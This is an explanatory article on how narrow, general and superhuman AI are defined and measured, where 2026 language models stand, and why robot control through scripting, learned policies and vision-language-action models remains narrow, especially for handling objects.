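# Narrow and general artificial intelligence: where today's robots stand and the forecast of AGI by 2040

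## What narrow, general and superhuman AI mean

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort it into three levels. Narrow AI does one job or a few related jobs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at almost all mental tasks, and superhuman AI, or superintelligence, would far outperform them. In a common forecast, today's robots have narrow intelligence, AGI arrives around 2040, and superintelligence follows soon after.

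*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives typical definitions of the three levels. A narrow system performs a single function at human level or better but cannot adapt to new goals and contexts. AGI can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a person can. Superintelligence surpasses people in virtually all domains and might set its own goals.

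Definitions vary slightly, but these three cover most usage. Narrow AI (ANI) is competent only at the tasks or in the settings it was built or trained for. AGI matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how well it must do them and on whether physical work counts. Superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, so it requires breadth as well as superhuman skill. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, but it is still narrow AI because it can only play chess.

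The ambition to build general AI is older than the term AGI, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces to Mark Gubrud. In 1997 he wrote of machines that would rival the human brain and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, did not know of Gubrud's paper when he suggested the same phrase in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers then needed a contrasting term, "narrow AI", for the systems they already had, such as chess programs and speech recognisers.

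In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind, from "strong AI", the thesis that a computer running the right program would actually have a mind. These terms are often confused with narrow and general AI, but Searle's distinction does not concern how many tasks a machine can do. A system that could do every job in an office but had no inner life would be AGI without being strong AI. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* attributes the confusion to a habit of treating consciousness as either a precondition or a result of general intelligence.

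### Two tests of narrowness

Calling a system narrow can mean that it covers few tasks, or that its engineers have to adjust it when the task changes because it cannot adjust itself. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph on the range between narrow and general AI, calls the two properties at issue "coverage" and "autonomy of adaptation". A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

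A classic chess program does badly on both. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes its two parts. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. The program picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. To make such a program play draughts, programmers have to write new rules for the search and a new evaluation, because draughts has different pieces. Later programs learned their own evaluations by playing against themselves, so one method could serve for both chess and Go. Plaat describes this as progress towards "somewhat more general intelligence", though it is limited to board games, where someone supplies the rules and every game has a clear result.

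A conventional welding arm in a car factory is narrower still. A technician programs a path, and the arm repeats it. When a different door comes down the line, the technician programs a different path. Some arms have sensors that correct for small shifts in the part, but these corrections don't enable the arm to do a different task, such as tightening a bolt.

Language models are hard to classify as narrow or general. They handle an extremely wide range of tasks, and Kriuk, who doubts that larger models alone will lead to AGI, concedes that one model can write poetry, summarise law and debug code. But Kriuk argues that people still have to adapt the model to each new job by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it (training it further on examples from that job) or choosing which documents to feed it. In each case, Kriuk writes, "The human has been moved, not removed." The model also cannot alter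 its own structure when a problem would suit a different kind of program. On this view, scaling up models produces a broader kind of narrow intelligence.

Kriuk's measure seems too strict because it counts every setting that a person must choose, including the wording of a prompt. A new employee needs a briefing too, and nobody calls the employee narrow for that reason. Narrowness depends on how much somebody must build before the system can do something new. Fine-tuning is better evidence of it, because engineers have to gather data and change the model before it can do the work.

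Even that can be difficult to settle. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI models into unfamiliar interactive environments that they have to work out for themselves. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the leading models of the time. By July, *PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, cited a project that had reached about 99% on the benchmark's public environments by giving frontier models "the right harness", meaning the software around a model that manages such things as its memory and tools. The low scores come from a different, partly private set of environments, so comparing the two results does not give the harness's exact effect. If engineers tailored the harness to this benchmark, they did much of the adapting themselves, but if the same harness works on unrelated tasks, it is fair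 to treat it as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

### Measuring generality

The labels "narrow" and "general" alone cannot classify a system that is broad but uneven, so several groups have tried to grade generality. The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) classifies systems on a grid by performance and breadth. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. The paper's examples date from its first version, in 2023.

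| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None yet |
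| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish; the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The table compares models with skilled adults. In law, that means people who practise it, so a model that only knows more law than a randomly chosen adult has not reached level 2. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers do not fill jobs with randomly selected people either. Todd also notes that the paper's 2025 update still rated the best models "emerging", not "competent". The table sets thresholds but does not specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass, so two careful readers can put the same model in different rows.

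The grid's division of breadth into narrow and general is also coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this split and grade generality in five levels. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains. Both changes make room for a system that can clearly do more than a single task but lacks human breadth.

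*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and each domain's points are divided among smaller abilities. Mathematics, for example, gives 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Long-term memory storage gives 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The AGI score is the sum across all ten domains, and 100% means AGI.

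| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

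The rows are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could solve a calculus problem but not remember it a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers work around such gaps by, for instance, putting all of a project's documents into the model's working memory each time. They consider this inefficient and a poor substitute for learning when a job lasts days or weeks.

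Adding up the points is the weakest step. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed even though it retains nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the arithmetic mean, because it lets a strength in one domain offset a failure in another. Using the geometric mean instead, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, would reduce GPT-5's score to zero because one of its domain scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile beside it. They also chose to weight the domains equally, and some of the scores depend on judgment, since people may grade the tasks by hand and disagree.

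*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, credits this one with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can drop the awkward ones after seeing how a model performs. It also notes a further limit, which is that the score measures coverage across domains and does not require transfer to novel conditions. The score therefore mostly measures the first of the two tests above.

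The 57% score is also out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for their work still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on their published table. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5. On a broad capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, and newer models have scored higher. The index can't be converted into an AGI score, but the increase does mean that 57% is a poor description of the best AI at the end of 2026.

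Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind have proposed a stricter procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate what percentage of the people each system beats on each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, a lower bar than the skilled practitioners in the Morris grid. A system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each one. The procedure is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

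### Are people general?

All these schemes use people as the measure of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for what mattered to survival, and that people fail to notice because they cannot see their own blind spots. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, yet chess proved much easier for computers, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. An ordinary chess program beats him comfortably, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

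Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem.

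Goldfeder and colleagues make the stronger case about the word, but their argument does less damage to the definitions. "Matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks" remains a meaningful target that researchers can at least try to test, even if human abilities are a small part of all possible abilities. Although the theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything, it allows for one as broad as a person. The more useful part of the paper is its replacement for AGI, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which means AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that they do, and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. The natural measure of this is how quickly a system learns a new task, which is the second test of narrowness and one that the common definitions mostly neglect.

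### Is the best AI of late 2026 still narrow?

O'Neill and colleagues write that most experts still classify current AI, including ChatGPT, as narrow. They cite no count of experts, and the classification fits badly with their own definition of narrow AI as a system with a single function, because the same ChatGPT model drafts contracts and fixes software.

The case against calling today's AI "narrow" has become much stronger during 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) opens with a list of recent achievements: gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The original hypothesis dates from 1859,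 and no training set contained a proof of it. Results like these are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only repeat tasks its makers prepared it for, though mathematics suits AI unusually well because a machine can check the work.

Some go further and say that AGI is already here. Goldfeder and colleagues cite two such claims, one of them from 2023. In late 2026 the consultancy Forrester made the same claim in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its standard for this first stage of AGI is effectiveness "within a specific domain and under close supervision". That standard is easy to meet and sounds more like a description of good narrow AI.

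The evidence on the other side is about reliability. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built a test from questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four slight variations. They put each question to 18 models six times and calculated two scores from the results. The usual score is the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try. The other, much harsher score is the chance that it answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, which means sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

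The five leading models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen tries at a question had to be right. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Some drop is expected even if errors are random, and in that case Astra would get sixteen right in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from such consistent failures and half from answers that varied between runs.

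These figures do not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions because at least one model had failed them, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They also gave people the original question from each family, with only pen and paper, but did not ask anyone to answer sixteen times in a row. On the questions that stayed in the test, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try scores of the best models. That figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because a question stayed in only if at least three out of four people had solved it.

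Models and people go wrong in different places. The human volunteers did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic, and the models showed the opposite order. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More thinking time hardly helped with visual questions. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low, its score on the harsher measure fell by 42.4 points in mathematics but by only 3.1 points in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses. A robot has to judge positions and paths all the time, so this weakness matters more for machines that handle objects than for those that write text.

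In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the question had changed. This is a narrow sort of mistake because the model failed to adapt and gave the answer it had learned for one question to a different one. Longer tasks add more chances to fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, still failed in roughly one attempt in three, although more capable agents have appeared since.

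On balance, "narrow" no longer describes the best language models well, because they cover too many fields and have solved problems that nobody had solved before. But they have not been shown to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, as AGI requires, and they still have basic gaps in vision and probably in memory. A graded scale describes them better than either "narrow" or "general". A welding arm is still narrow, but the familiar picture of AI is wrong to treat the state of robots as the state of AI in general.

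### Does AGI have to do physical work?

How far robots hold AGI back depends on whether AGI has to include physical work, and the definitions give different answers.

Several definitions of general AI exclude physical ability. The "general" column of the Morris grid covers only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability adds to a system's generality but isn't required for it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) discusses this position alongside Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Hassabis speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task". Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a version of the theory they rely on that has sixteen domains, and the six that Hendrycks and colleagues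 dropped are the physical or sensory ones.

Mind and hardware are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Much of the skill in tying a shoelace lies in deciding, many times a second, how to respond to what the fingers feel, and better motors would not supply that skill. Burnell and colleagues come closer to this view when they list motor movements, along with speech and text, among the outputs a mind can generate. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues and gives the sensory and motor domain its own score.

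Other definitions require physical abilities. In the best-known test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) observe that people often picture AGI as having a body. They define five levels of embodied AGI and place the systems of 2025 between the first and the second. In the 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues quote, AI researchers were also asked about machines that outperform people at all tasks, cognitive and physical.

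Other definitions do not mention physical work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires a flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as people are. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nursing, building and cooking are economically valuable, so whether software alone could meet this definition depends on whether "most" is measured by jobs, hours or wages.

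Hendrycks and colleagues address this problem with a second term, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. They treat it as a separate milestone from AGI. A system could therefore reach AGI in their sense even if no robot could pass Wozniak's coffee test, and a forecaster who predicts AGI in 2040 could be right about software but wrong about robots by many years.

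## How robots are controlled and why that makes them narrow

A robot's control system turns a goal and a set of sensor readings into signals for the motors. Control systems differ mainly in how much of this work a person does beforehand. For a welding arm, an engineer decides every movement. The most flexible robots take a written instruction and a few camera images and generate the movements themselves, but only after people have recorded thousands of hours of examples.

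### Scripted motion

A technician programs a welding arm with a list of positions and speeds for the welding tip. The controller calculates which joint angles put the tip at each position, a step called inverse kinematics. Many times a second, it compares each joint's target angle with the measured angle and drives the motor harder when the gap is larger. If a car door arrives five centimetres out of place and the arm has no sensor to detect this, the arm still follows its programmed path precisely and welds the wrong spot.

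Engineers can also script how hard an arm pushes. For more than 40 years they have known how to make one write on a whiteboard without crushing the marker. They program the arm to behave as if it had a spring and shock absorber attached, soft toward the board and stiff along its surface. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, who spent many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says these classical methods need a lot of knowledge about the robot, its surroundings and the task, so the engineer has to start again when any of these changes.

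### Policies that learn one task

Engineers can also train a neural network to produce the movements. The trained network is a policy, the term for any program or network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement.

One way to train a policy is by imitation. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method. An operator steers the robot by remote control, often by moving a second copy of the arm, and records the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Each recording is called a demonstration. The network takes in camera images and joint positions and learns to output the movement the operator made in that situation. This works for jobs too varied to script, such as folding a towel, which can lie bunched up in countless ways.

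Holson also notes that the robot can only do as well as its operator, who gets no force feedback from its wrists, has no sense of touch through its fingers and can do little with them except open and close the hand. Judging from videos, he estimates a precision of one to three centimetres. Folding towels and T-shirts is possible within these limits. A policy trained on towels also has no examples to draw on when the robot is given a shirt with one sleeve inside out.

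The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the network practises and gets a numerical reward for success. To learn to walk, it practises in a simulation of the robot's body. Engineers used to model a leg as an upside-down pendulum and write equations for each movement. Kuindersma says that trained policies now handle coordination, balance and collision avoidance together. A walking policy can cope with a shove or a patch of rough ground, but it can't do any other task.

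### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, so a single network can handle many tasks. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023. Developers start with a vision-language model, which can recognize a cup or a sink in a picture because it has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts. They then attach a smaller network, the "action expert", that generates movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a model from the company Physical Intelligence, adds 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for actions to a vision-language model with 3 billion.

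The action expert learns from demonstrations. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, plus a public collection from 22 robots. Each training example pairs the images and joint positions at one moment with the movements that came next. The model predicts 50 movements at a time, called an action chunk. A chunk lasts one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. Shorter chunks let the robot correct itself sooner but make its motion less smooth.

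Earlier VLAs wrote out movements one piece at a time, the way a language model writes words. Many newer ones use flow matching, a variant of the diffusion method behind image generators. Training starts with a recorded chunk $Y_0$ and a chunk of pure random noise $Y_1$, and blends them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network has to work out which direction leads from the recording to the noise. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which describes a VLA built on the Qwen language models, sets this out as a training objective. Without the bookkeeping for robots with different numbers of joints, it is:

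$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(Y_\tau,\tau,c)-(Y_1-Y_0)\big\|^2,\qquad Y_\tau=(1-\tau)Y_0+\tau Y_1$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's guess at the direction, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $c$ is the context: the images, the instruction and a description of the robot. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many recordings, noise samples and values of $\tau$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the squared error as small as possible. To produce a movement, the model begins with fresh noise at $\tau=1$ and takes a few steps of size $\delta$ in the opposite direction, until it reaches $\tau=0$:

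$$Y_{\tau-\delta}=Y_\tau-\delta\,v_\theta(Y_\tau,\tau,c)$$

Flow matching builds the plan from noise in steps because people do the same job in different ways. Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and a cup, and half the operators reached round it to the left and half to the right. A network trained only to minimise its error in predicting the movement would output the average of the two routes, and the gripper would knock over the glass. The first step of flow matching also moves the plan towards the middle, but the remaining noise leaves it slightly to one side. At lower noise levels, the network moves the plan towards the nearer route, so the finished plan goes left or right.

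After this broad training, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, carefully chosen set of demonstrations for one task. Black and colleagues say that their base model performs many tasks at only a "rudimentary" level and complex ones, such as folding laundry, need this second stage.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later model from the same company, largely does not need that stage for tasks already in its training data. The data includes failures and clumsy attempts, and people labelled the recordings for quality and mistakes. When the robot runs, its prompt specifies quality 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. The single model performed roughly as well as versions the company had specialised for individual tasks.

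Robots still need extra training for new tasks. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained policies fail many new tasks without practice. After a single demonstration, they could make a rough attempt, but in some simulated tasks this succeeded less than 5% of the time. A second, smaller network then learned corrections by trial and error, and about six hours of this improved the success rate on a real two-armed robot. This method takes much less human effort than giving hundreds of demonstrations, and the robot does more of the adapting itself, but a person usually needs less practice to learn a task such as putting a lid on a box after seeing it done once.

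### From a camera image to a motor command

Suppose somebody tells a two-armed robot running π0.7 to put a cup in the sink.

1. A planning network reads the instruction, checks it against the camera images and outputs the next small step, such as "pick up the cup".
2. An image generator can then produce pictures of the near future from the robot's own cameras, in this case with the gripper closed around the cup. It makes new ones every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.
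3. The system resizes the camera images to 448 by 448 pixels. An encoder converts these, some recent frames and the generated pictures into lists of numbers, and the model processes them together with the text and the current joint positions.
4. The action expert starts with 50 random movements and refines them in five steps into a plan for the next second. Each movement contains a target position for every joint.
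5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Meanwhile the model works on the next chunk, using newer images.
6. For each joint, a simple controller sets the turning force of the motor. In its basic form the force equals $k_p(q_{\text{target}}-q)-k_d\dot q$, where $q$ is the measured angle and $\dot q$ the speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the motion.
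7. Once the gripper holds the cup, the planning network switches to "put the cup in the sink", and the cycle repeats.

The last stage of control is much the same as in a welding arm, but the targets come from a different source. This loop does not directly measure how hard the gripper is squeezing the cup, because the model's inputs are images, text and joint positions.

### Predicting video as well as movement

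World-action models are designed to make more use of video, which is far more plentiful than robot recordings. They predict future camera frames and the robot's movements together. A network that can predict what happens when a hand lifts a cup has learned something about how cups behave, which should help it choose movements. But training still requires recordings that combine video, movements and text, and those are rare.

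*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way round this. A video model generates a short clip of the robot doing the task, and a second network works out which movements would produce that clip. The second network learns how a small change in each joint shifts every pixel in the image, then works backwards from the pixel shifts to the joint movements. It can learn from recordings of the robot moving without a task. To use a different robot, engineers replace only the second network. The weak point is the step from video to movement, where a small error can make the robot fail even if the video plan is perfect.

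### Why robots stay narrow

Language models became broad by training on a huge and varied record of human writing, but no similar record of robot movements existed. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) compares about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) for a large language model with about a million episodes (recorded attempts at a task) for the largest robot collection it lists. The comparison exaggerates the gap because each episode contains many images and movements. The robot collections also date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have gathered much more data since. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot data, ten times as much as π0.

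A person has been awake for roughly a hundred thousand hours by the age of 17. Teenagers can wash dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a shortage of hours cannot be the whole reason robots are narrow. People are also born with an evolved body and brain, and their hours contain far more variety and constant touch.

Errors also build up over a sequence of movements. If each stage of a job succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a five-stage job succeeds 77% of the time and a twenty-stage job only 36%. Real robots often do worse than this because one mistake makes the next more likely. When the gripper nudges the cup onto its side, for example, the cameras show a scene that may not appear in any demonstration. Black and colleagues point out that tidy demonstrations don't teach a model how to recover because they contain hardly any mistakes, so they mix in less polished data.

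Contact causes a different problem. A two-millimetre error hardly matters while an arm moves through empty air, but when the arm is holding an egg, the same error can make it drop or crush the egg, especially if the arm is stiff and heavy. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that VLAs basically learn to move between defined poses. A common workaround is to move slowly, which is partly why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

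People deal with contact through touch. Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He also describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and needed four times as long. Newman (2026) reports in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

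Poor touch can't explain all of the robots' shortfall, though. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person steers them remotely. The operator feels little or nothing through the robot, so much of the shortfall must come from the control software. But operators have handled objects all their lives and can guess from sight how heavy a mug is and how firmly to hold it. A network trained on images and positions lacks that experience.

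A policy also depends on the robot it learned on. The same joint angles put a longer arm in a different place, and some robots take joint positions as commands while others take the position of the gripper. *Qwen-VLA* handles this by adding a written description of the robot to every instruction, including the number of arms and the number of commands per second. A policy also depends on where the camera is. The network learns to connect the place where a cup appears in the image with a movement of the arm, and when somebody moves the camera, the same spot in the image corresponds to a different spot on the table.

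This dependence on a particular body and camera setup is getting weaker. Ai and colleagues trained a model on laundry demonstrations from a small, light robot but none from a much larger pair of industrial arms. The larger arms still folded shirts about as well as expert operators who were trying the job on those arms for the first time. The model also switched to gripping the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, whereas operators of the small robot had often tilted the gripper. Varied camera positions seem manageable too, since the system in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* worked with cameras placed ad hoc. Dependence on the body and cameras is probably the easiest cause of narrowness to reduce with more varied training.

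### Why moving is easier than handling

Robots have improved faster at moving through space than at using their hands, and most of the difficulties above explain why. To cross a room, a robot mainly has to avoid touching things. Its route is also simpler to specify than an arm's movements. In *Qwen-VLA*, each step of a route takes three numbers, two for the change in position and one for the change in heading, and a lower-level controller can do the rest. To handle objects, the model has to specify the movement of every joint in an arm and perhaps in a hand. Navigation mistakes are also easier to undo, because a robot can steer back after drifting ten centimetres off course but can't reverse the damage after dropping a glass.

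Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, describes walking on uneven ground as repeated contact "that is never perfectly anticipated". But the contact is always between the robot's own foot and some kind of floor, which a simulator can model well enough for millions of practice runs. Hands have to deal with cloth, dough, zips and jar lids, which are much harder to simulate. Walking robots also benefited from better hardware. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed springy electric motors that survive a bad step, and he recalls that with conventional motors the robot broke when a learned policy went wrong.

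Even the easier problem remains unsolved. Quanta asked Kuindersma and Agility's Jonathan Hurst whether their leading humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway, and Hurst answered, "Not reliably." Doorways may also require a robot to use a handle. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a set of posts from 2026, Brooks writes that no laboratory has demonstrated a robot that can get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Brooks has experience with household robots, since one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

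### Does Moravec's paradox explain it?

Moravec's paradox, the contrast between chess and walking, also applies to handling objects. A one-year-old can pick up a toy, but the same task is hard to automate. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution explains the paradox. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped perception and movement, so they work well without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning evolved recently and people do it slowly and badly. On this account, how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate, because people are unaware of most of the computation behind picking up a toy.

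The idea that older skills are harder to automate still describes the state of AI fairly well, since AI has produced new mathematics while robots struggle with door handles. But a skill's evolutionary age explains the difficulty less well. If age determined how hard a skill is to automate, walking should be harder than using tools, because animals have walked for hundreds of millions of years and made tools for only a few million. Yet robots learned to walk first. Language is also a recent skill, but computers remained poor at it for decades after they had mastered arithmetic.

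A better predictor of progress is whether a machine can easily get plenty of practice or examples and detect whether it has succeeded. Chess programs have a perfect simulator and a clear result for each game. Language models had text from the internet to learn from. Engineers working on walking robots have decent simulators, and a fall is an obvious sign of failure. Robots learning to handle objects have had none of these advantages. Evolution may still explain why people need so little practice, but robots are held back partly by a shortage of experience, which companies can try to buy.

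### Would more data be enough?

Optimists argue that robotics is where language processing was before large models. They think the hardware is good enough, the training method works, and performance will keep rising as companies collect more varied demonstrations. Tedrake has argued for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, although he thinks the science is at an early stage and says that "robots are still bad".

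Ai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this side. They trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their demonstrations or all of them, with and without quality labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though the added recordings were worse, while extra data could make models trained without labels worse. When they removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, performance on unfamiliar short tasks fell substantially. Removing a random fifth did much less harm, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

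It is harder to tell how far such results extend to truly new tasks. Ai and colleagues say that in very large collections, it is difficult to establish which tasks are new to the model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, π0.7 nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task, but Physical Intelligence later found small amounts of relevant data that might explain the result.

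Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data to train robots. He accepts that learning from examples transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but says that in each case engineers had first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, image systems used a network structure modelled on the visual cortex, and language models start from written text that software divides into tokens. Nothing similar exists for touch, which nobody knows how to record, store and replay. Videos of hands leave out the forces, so training on more of them doesn't supply the missing information. He also doubts that robots should learn a policy, which maps the current sensor readings to an action, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

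The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about missing forces. Many current image models, including the one inside Qwen-VLA, have dropped the structure copied from the visual cortex and learn more of the processing from data. π0.7 has a planning network and a short memory, which partly provide the plans that Brooks wants. But a model cannot learn from a signal that is not in its data and cannot be inferred from it. Some force can be inferred, for example when a sponge flattens under a finger, but the grip on a steel bolt leaves almost no visible trace.

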